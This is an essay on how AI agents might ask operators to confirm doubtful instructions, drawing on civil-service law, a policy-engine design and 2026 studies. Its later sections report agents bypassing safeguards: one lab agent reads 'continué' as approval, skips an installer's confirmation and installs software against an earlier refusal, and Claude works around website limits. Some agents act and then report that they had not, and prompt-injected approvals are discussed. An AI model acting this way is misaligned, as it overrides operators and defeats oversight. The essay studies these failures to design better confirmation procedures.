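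The result resembles Weber's official, who objects and then carries out the order if the superior insists. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case. Otherwise OpenAI would have to decide for everyone which instructions are good for society.

Two of the memory rules that KIberblick reports would also help with confirmations. A request made in one situation should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. So an operator who approved a deletion in March has not approved a similar one in June.

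Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* takes a different approach. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude and is used in training it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A model trained this way presumably relies more on judgement than on a fixed sequence of steps when deciding whether to raise a concern or decline a task. An operator who wants every doubtful deletion referred to a named person would have to build that rule into the agent's software. Operators should also check which model they are using, since Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and has specialised ones that don't fully fit it.

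Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) contains a similar warning about Claude.

An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product, and that Anthropic encourages readers to think of Claude as having a human being's moral character. Comparing AI agents with officials calls for the same caution, because a legislature enacted section 44 of the Austrian act and judges have interpreted it for decades, whereas a company can rewrite its own document whenever it likes. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that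 there is also little outside guidance on writing such documents.

### The escalate operation

Tallam's proposed architecture uses a separate policy engine to check what the agent plans and does, instead of relying on the model to follow such a document. The engine is one of the five planes in the title, and the other four carry out its decisions in a company's network, identity, device and data systems. Besides allowing or forbidding an act, the engine can pause the agent, reduce its permissions, or change, defer, undo or escalate the act.

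Escalating means sending the decision to a higher authority and suspending the agent until that authority responds. The engine saves the agent's current state, sends the chosen authority an explanation of the issue, and marks the request as pending. In Tallam's example, the engine detects that an agent's plan exceeds the risk allowed for the person who launched it. A human approver receives a summary, and the agent waits for an explicit yes or no. The approver can also let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

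The pause and defer operations also make an agent wait, but they treat a lack of reply differently. The last column of the table lists the civil service rule that each operation most resembles. These comparisons are also inferences.

| Operation | What the agent waits for | If nothing comes | Similar civil service rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A stated condition, with an optional time limit | The agent resumes when the time limit runs out | Portugal, where the official reports the unanswered request and then acts |
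| Defer | A stated condition, with a deadline | The engine decides again, often by pausing or escalating | Germany and the EU, where a doubtful order can go to the next level |
| Escalate | A response from a higher authority | The agent remains suspended | Taiwan, where an order can stay pending if the superior neither signs nor refuses |

If a company paused a doubtful deletion for one hour and then let it proceed, it would be treating silence as consent. Escalation avoids this, but the request can stay open forever. Tallam points out that an indefinite pause has the same observable effect as a denial.

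In the civil service, an official has to notice the problem and speak up, whereas here the engine can flag a problem that the model has missed. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, the blogger Patrick Lambert (2026) argues for placing the check outside the model because an instruction in a prompt is only one influence on the model's behavior and may drop out of its working memory. He mentions a company founder who said in April 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A rule that escalated every such call would have stopped this one, whatever the model had concluded.

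An outside check catches only what somebody thought to write a rule for. A model may detect something no rule mentions, such as a comment in a customer file that reads "lawsuit pending, do not delete". It therefore makes sense to let both the engine and the model request reconfirmation.

Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but not the whole system with a live agent. The core reached its decisions in less than ten millionths of a second, so almost all of the delay would come from waiting for the person to answer.

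### Deleting 40,000 customer records

Suppose the marketing manager of an online furniture shop tells an agent to delete the records of all customers who have not ordered for three years. The agent finds 40,000 records. Suppose also that the law requires the shop to keep invoices for six years, and that 6,500 of these records contain invoices less than six years old.

The agent should put its question to the shop's records manager, because the marketing manager is not entitled to decide what the shop has to keep. The request could read:

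> I have an instruction to permanently delete 40,000 customer records, including the backups. But 6,500 of them contain invoices less than six years old, which the company may have to keep by law. I have found no other copies of these invoices. Should I delete all 40,000 records, only the other 33,500, or none? I will delete nothing until you answer. The full list is attached.

The request describes the deletion, states its size and notes that nobody can undo it. It also identifies the records that cause the concern and proposes a smaller deletion that would avoid the problem. The records manager can answer in one sentence without opening the database.

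If she replies, "Thanks, looks good, please finish the clean-up today," this should not count as confirmation. She may mean all 40,000 records or only the 33,500, and she may have read only the first line. The reply would probably also fail the Austrian test for a written confirmation. The agent should ask again, more briefly, whether she wants it to delete the 6,500 records with recent invoices.

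An operator's reply of "Delete the 33,500 records without recent invoices and keep the other 6,500" is sufficient. The operator could also reply, "Delete all 40,000. I checked this morning that the accounting system has copies of the invoices." This is sufficient because it names the act and resolves the concern.

The answer "Delete all 40,000, including the 6,500 with invoices" is harder to judge. It would be enough in Austria, but an EU official would have to refer it to the next level of authority because it gives no reasons. The EU approach is better for a permanent deletion, since asking one more question takes far less work than reconstructing thousands of invoices. The agent should ask whether copies exist, and refer the matter to someone more senior if the records manager will not say.

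A confirmation should cover only the records on the attached list. If the agent repeats the search on Thursday and finds 33,900 records without recent invoices, it may delete the 33,500 on the list but has to ask about the other 400. It should also check the list again just before deleting, in case one of the customers has placed an order since.

Afterwards, the system stores the request, the list, the answer, the records manager's name, the times and the result. The agent should get the number of deleted records from the database rather than assume the deletion worked. According to KIberblick, the Model Spec forbids a model from claiming that something has been deleted if it does not know whether it has.

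If nobody answers, the agent deletes nothing. It has no specific concern about the 33,500 records, so it could arguably delete those. But the records manager may have a reason to stop the whole deletion, and storing the records for a few more days costs almost nothing.

The request should not stay open for months, though, because data protection law may require the shop to delete data it no longer needs. The shop could set the request to go to the records manager's deputy after two working days and to expire after five. The instruction would then lapse, as an unconfirmed order does in Austria, and the agent would tell both managers that all 40,000 records are still there. Anyone who still wanted the deletion would have to order it again.

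### Responsibility without liability

In Chile and Germany, confirmation releases the official from responsibility for the order. An AI agent bears no such responsibility, since nobody can dismiss it for misconduct, sue it or put it on trial. One of the main reasons for the civil service procedure therefore does not apply to agents.

The other reasons for asking for confirmation still apply to an AI system, because they don't depend on what the subordinate stands to lose. The person who has to answer may reconsider, the answer establishes what the operator wants, and there is a record of who insisted.

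The record can also help divide responsibility among people. In the furniture shop, one manager gave the instruction, another confirmed it and a software company supplied the agent. If the tax office later asks for the missing invoices, the shop has to answer for them. But the record will show whether the records manager knew about the invoices or the agent never mentioned them.

An AI agent may be even more willing to object because it has no career and so does not face the reprisals that the Taiwanese officials described. But developers know that operators can switch to a product that requests confirmation less often, which could create similar pressure not to object.

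Liability also makes officials careful, and an AI agent needs another source of care. Training can provide some, but Bandara and colleagues point out that a language model can reach different conclusions about the same case on different runs, because its output is partly random. A clerk who notices one missing hearing will probably notice the next, but an agent might ask about the invoices in one run and delete them in another. For known dangers, a fixed rule in the policy engine is more reliable. For example, a rule could escalate any deletion involving invoices less than six years old.

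### Who may confirm

Suppose the agent is waiting for an answer when an e-mail arrives: "Records management here. Delete all 40,000, accounting has copies." The wording is sufficient, but a former employee with a grudge could have written it. An attacker could also hide a similar sentence in a document the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Bandara and colleagues list this weakness as one difference between models and people, who generally resist crude attempts to override their rules. Officials can also recognise a superior's voice or ask in person.

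The best protection is to make the agent rely on more than an answer's text to decide whether it is genuine. The records manager could log in to a separate page that shows the request and record her choice there. The agent could read this page but not change it. Each answer would carry the number of its request, so nobody could reuse a "yes" she gave to a different deletion. Taiwan's signature requirement serves a similar purpose.

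A login shows who answered but not whether that person had the authority to decide. Tallam addresses this with a rule about delegation. Let K₀ be the set of acts that the first person in a chain may perform, K₁ the set passed on to the first agent, K₂ the set passed on to the next, and so on. Each set must lie within the one before it:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

The last agent in the chain may do only what every set of permissions in the chain allows, and each permission expires after a fixed time.

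Suppose the marketing manager is allowed to delete customer records unless they contain recent invoices. An agent working for him is not allowed to delete the 6,500 records, even if its database account would let it. His confirmation would not change this, because he cannot pass on a power he does not have. The records manager, who does have it, would presumably have to give the agent a new permission herself, which she could limit to the attached list and to one day.

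Tallam also allows an agent with more authority to decide an escalated request. That can work for small matters the operator has delegated. Letting an agent approve a permanent deletion would weaken the procedure considerably, because no person would have reconsidered the instruction.

None of this helps if someone steals the records manager's password or uses her unlocked computer. A telephone call to her would be an easy additional check before an agent destroys thousands of invoices, though it would be excessive for most requests.

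### When nobody is watching

Deemed withdrawal puts pressure on a superior who has read an objection and would rather not sign anything. But an AI agent may ask for confirmation when the only person who could answer is asleep. The agent then can't infer from the silence what the operator wants, and the rule puts no pressure on anyone.

But the rule does not require the agent to interpret the silence. If the act is irreversible and waiting is harmless, the agent should wait, whether the records manager is asleep, on holiday or avoiding the question. The operator loses some time and can give the instruction again in the morning.

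Cases are harder when stopping also causes damage. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's website to a new server overnight and discovers halfway through that the new server stores customers' passwords without encryption. Continuing would expose the passwords, but stopping would leave the shop offline until morning. Civil service laws require officials to carry out urgent orders at once, but that would be a poor general rule for an agent that has just found a good reason not to.

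The agent should have checked the new server before it switched off the old one. In Tallam's architecture, the engine can examine the whole plan before the agent takes the first step, and can block each act without side effects until the agent carries it out. After that, somebody has to reverse the act, and some acts, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be reversed. Early questions are therefore more useful, as they are for Austrian officials.

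An operator can also prepare for problems that nobody could have found earlier. Before a task runs unattended, the operator should name someone the agent can wake and specify what to do if that person does not respond. For the website, the agent could return to the old server and try again the next day. If the operator can do neither, the agent should not start an overnight task that it cannot safely interrupt.

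### How often to ask

Every request takes up someone's time. Mirsky notes that people may find an agent's questions intrusive or distracting, especially if they are frequent or come at a bad moment. If an agent asked the records manager about each of the 6,500 records separately, and each answer took a minute, she would spend about 108 hours answering. One request covering all of them might take her five minutes.

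A rough calculation can help to decide when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the instruction is wrong, L the loss if the agent carries out a wrong instruction, q the probability that the person asked would notice the error, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

p × q × L > c

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the shop has no other copies of the invoices and that reconstructing them would cost €100,000. If the records manager would notice the problem half the time, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €2,500. Five minutes of her time at €60 an hour cost €5, so the agent should ask. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an internal newsletter has the wrong heading, which someone could correct for €10. Asking would then prevent an expected loss of at most €1, so the agent should send the newsletter without asking.

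The calculation depends on accurate estimates, and an agent may badly misjudge p. The value of q will also fall if requests arrive so often that people stop reading them. The operator's losses may also exclude harm to others, such as a customer who needs an old invoice for a warranty claim. Operators should therefore also list acts that an agent must always ask about if there is any specific concern. Tallam suggests a suitable category, acts that nobody can fully reverse, and requires explicit authorisation for those that nobody can reverse at all.

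Officials are likely to ask for confirmation too rarely because objecting risks annoying a superior, while an AI agent loses nothing by asking and is likely to do it too often. Just as Austrian law disregards wilful objections, an operator could limit an agent's questions by reviewing them every month and removing any rule that triggers questions but has never led anyone to change an instruction. The review should exempt rules about rare but serious harm, since a useful warning about invoices might prevent harm only once in five years.

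### Instructions that no answer can authorise

Suppose the records manager replies, "Delete all 40,000. The tax auditors are coming on Thursday and must not see those invoices." The answer is explicit, comes from the right person and refers to the right records, but following it would mean destroying evidence. The agent should refuse, as an Austrian official may refuse a confirmed order to commit a crime.

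If the agent had known about the auditors from the start, it should not have asked for reconfirmation. Asking implies that the right answer would settle the matter, and an operator who has heard the question a few times will learn to answer "yes". The agent should say that it will not carry out the instruction and, if possible, offer to carry out the lawful part.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar division. According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override its user-level principles, but only the document itself can set rules at the highest level, called root. The October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user's confirmation can now settle more questions about side effects. However, Mowshowitz reports that he consulted an AI model and its answer identified no practical change.

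An agent can be wrong about what it must refuse. The records manager may have been joking, or the auditors may already have copies of every invoice. An official who wrongly refuses an order can explain this to a court, but an agent can at best explain itself to the operator. The best reply to this objection is that a wrongful refusal usually does limited damage, because the records manager can delete the records herself. She then has to do it under her own name, without an agent to log the deletion as a routine clean-up.

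The records manager could also give the instruction to another agent, much as the superior in the Taiwanese procurement case turned to a new colleague. This is even easier with AI because, as Bandara and colleagues note, language models keep no memory of rules between sessions, so a new session may have no record of the earlier refusal. Under the Model Spec, GPT should not get round restrictions by delegating, but a person can still start again. The policy engine could prevent this if it kept a list of refused and expired requests and checked it before any agent touched the same records. A second attempt to delete the 6,500 invoices would then go to someone above her, together with her first answer.

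## How AI agents and human approvers handle confirmation

A confirmation procedure works only if the agent stops at the right moment and the person reads its question before answering. Studies from 2026 found that agents often carried on when they should have stopped, and that most people in one experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Tasks an agent should not simply carry out

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents built on 17 language models refrain from acting when they should. They generated 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for actions such as sending e-mails and deleting files. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. The other task differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason not to, such as a contradiction in the instruction, and the agent passes it only if it explicitly refuses or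 asks for clarification.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent. The table breaks the scores down by the reason for holding back.

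| Reason not to act | Average of 17 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% | 38% | 97% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% | 25% | 76% |
| A risk emerges during the task | 55% | 34% | 74% |
| The instruction omits a necessary detail | 51% | 34% | 69% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 39% | 19% | 53% |
| The act is drastic | 36% | 7% | 53% |
| The instruction contradicts itself | 33% | 15% | 69% |
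| Two sources of information conflict | 28% | 15% | 40% |

A contradiction in an instruction is easier for an agent to miss than a missing tool, because the agent can follow one half of the instruction and ignore the other, but cannot finish the job without the tool. Agents did the job 90 per cent of the time when the instruction was consistent, but held back only 41 per cent of the time when it contradicted itself. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, than with tasks that only required a report.

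These results suggest that agents ask too few questions rather than too many, even though, unlike the Taiwanese officials, they have no careers to protect. Across all models, agents passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have held back from. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the second group. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues cite from other researchers, is that tests rewarding only finished tasks build in a bias towards compliance.

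Developers have released newer models since this test, so the scores may be out of date. But newer models do not always hold back more reliably. Successive Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and successive Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it even as they got better at completing tasks.

### Asking, refusing and stopping in silence

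Suppose a traveller tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, which has only aisle seats left. The agent could ask whether an aisle seat would do, refuse to make the change, or stop without saying anything. The traveller keeps the old booking in all three cases, but only asking gives the traveller a way to get the new one. If the agent says nothing, the traveller may go to the airport at the wrong time.

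AgentAbstain counts both asking and refusing as success, so its scores do not show how often agents ask. In runs where agents should have held back, they refused or asked in 59.9 per cent, left the critical act undone without explaining why in 17.8 per cent, and went ahead without objecting in 19.7 per cent. In the other 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, they acted and then wrote as if they had not.

This last group is small but the most dangerous, because a user who believes nothing has happened has no reason to check. Seven models cancelled a flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Two others made unauthorised transfers of $500 after reporting that the verification tool was missing.

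When the problem emerged only during a task, the agent had already received the relevant information from one of its tools in 74 per cent of the failures. Some agents repeated the warning before ignoring it. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. A rule outside the model that blocks the act until somebody answers could have prevented such failures, but more thorough searching would not have.

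Agents ask questions in everyday use. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum page, reproduces a summary of an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but the count does not show whether the questions concerned the steps that mattered.

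### A filler word taken as approval

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university research lab that went well beyond its authority. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the lab's daily computer work and could run almost any command. Its instructions were to "ask first" when uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Nothing settled which instruction took priority, and no rule covered installing software.

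The head of the lab asked this agent and its reviewer, a second agent, to assess a tool for programmers. The first agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewer objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the head of the lab agreed not to install it. The reviewer told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

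Six hours later the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

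The installer paused to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the register that listed the agent's 17 existing ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and attempted a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. After twelve minutes the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package within a day, but only a fuller investigation several days later uncovered the 107 components.

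The agent's message was worded like a request but left no time for an answer. "Continué" did not refer to an installation, and it could hardly reverse a decision that the agent had not mentioned. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce an earlier refusal instead of leaving it as a message, and that an agent should need new authorisation each time it moves to a more powerful kind of command. With such a block, the agent could have misread "continué" without doing any damage.

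The conflicting instructions, the enthusiastic thread and the agent's earlier preference for the tool may all have contributed, but one case cannot show which mattered most. The system had run with the same access for about two weeks without a comparable incident, so such a period is poor evidence that an agent will ask for confirmation when it should.

### Working around a restriction

The lab's agent treated the installer's question as an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web tool.

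Claude also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that one model told a police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

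A list of incidents cannot show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped. But these cases reveal a gap in any procedure that relies on the agent to recognise a doubtful instruction. The instruction may be ordinary, such as finding a figure on a website, and the doubt may arise only when the agent finds that the site charges a fee. The agent should then ask whether it may pay or look elsewhere. If there is nobody to ask, as may happen in an automated test, it should stop and report that it could not get the figure.

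### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

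Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on the study that CFA UK summarises.

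But experienced users also interrupt more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the same study, puts the rate at 5 per cent of turns for users with about ten sessions and around 9 per cent for more experienced users. They seem to stop checking every step and watch for signs of trouble instead. This can work well when somebody can undo a mistake, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has just deleted a database. Some users may also simply have changed a default setting that never suited them, according to the study.

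### Why a high approval rate proves little

A careful reviewer will approve almost every request if almost all of them are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would cause harm. Anna and Ben each review all of them, and each approves 970 and rejects 30.

| | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
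|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 2 | 97% |
| Ben | 2 of 20 | 28 of 980 | 18 | 97% |

Ben approves nine times as many harmful requests as Anna, although their overall approval rates are identical. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 20 harmful requests and so approve 98 per cent, a higher rate than Ben's or Anna's.

In general, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless requests the reviewer wrongly rejects. The approval rate A is then

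A = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Here h is 0.02. Anna's c is 0.9 and her f is about 0.012, while Ben's c is 0.1 and his f is about 0.029. Both sets of numbers give an A of 0.97, so knowing A and h is not enough to work out c, the number that matters for safety.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it still takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. This may be true, but the rate does not establish it. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, and suggests that they examine plans more closely than commands. That may be so, but they may also reject a plan because it is a draft and they have thought of something better, or because plans deserve rejection more often than commands do.

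### Planting a dangerous command

To measure what reviewers catch, researchers have to know in advance which requests are harmful. For the August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the command did no damage.

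Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check from Anthropic blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. At the testers' overall rate, a reviewer would catch about three of the 20 harmful requests in the example, much closer to Ben's result than to Anna's.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no data of their own to lose. Developers may look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with its automated check. The fall in attention during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

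The automated check can also misjudge whether a user has consented. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. The lab's agent made a similar mistake with "continué".

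Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the tester experiment, that advice makes sense only if the review requires more scrutiny than answering another prompt in a long series.

### When to ask

The results suggest that agents should ask fewer questions. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. In interactive Claude sessions, the agent spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

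Each question is also worth less when the approver is tired, because they are less likely to notice an error. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an order for office chairs has the wrong delivery address, which would cost €500 to fix, and that checking takes a minute of the approver's time, worth €1. If the approver would notice half of such errors, the question is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × €500 = €2.50, so the agent should ask. If the approver has already answered 50 prompts and would notice only one error in 20, the question is worth €0.25, so the agent should not ask.

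Asking the same tired approver about the furniture shop's permanent deletion would still be worthwhile, because the value of asking falls from €2,500 to €250 but the cost is only about €5. That approver would miss the error 19 times out of 20, though, so the operator should cut the questions about chairs to help the approver pay attention to the one about invoices.

An automated check can help by handling routine acts. When Anthropic's check blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. However, an agent looking for another way may find one that defeats the purpose of the block, as Claude did on the websites. Anthropic's system includes an instruction to Claude not to do this, but for permanent deletions or large payments, sending the first block straight to a person would be safer.

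The agent also has to ask early enough. If it is changing a flight, it should look for a suitable seat before it cancels the old booking.

### What the request should say

The testers saw ordinary permission prompts, so the experiment measured routine approval, not how people respond to a stated concern. A request that explains why an act may be wrong should make the approver more attentive. Researchers could test this by planting the same dangerous command with every tester and telling half of them in one sentence what could go wrong. If both groups approved it equally often, better wording would not be enough to make approvers more attentive.

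One engineer in the workforce study, quoted by Fortin, compared managing agents to looking after small children, who make as much fuss about an unopened drink as about a bleeding finger. A serious request should therefore look different from a routine one and start with the consequence, such as "This permanently deletes 6,500 invoices", rather than the name of a database command.

The approver should not have to rely on the agent's description alone. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from the material its automated check reads, because a statement such as "the user has already agreed" could lead the check to a bad decision. Such statements could presumably sway people too. The software should therefore show the exact command and its target beside the agent's explanation, and take figures such as the number of records directly from the database.

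A request should also mention any earlier refusal. The agent in the university lab could have written:

> You decided earlier today not to install this tool, partly because nobody had checked its security. I think it would fix our configuration problem, but nobody has done that check yet. Should I keep to your decision, or install the tool for this project only?

"Continué" would not have answered this question, so the agent would have had to ask again. A choice between two described acts is safer than a yes-or-no prompt because even an approver answering out of habit has to pick one. For the most serious acts, the operator could also send the request to a colleague who has not been approving other requests all afternoon.
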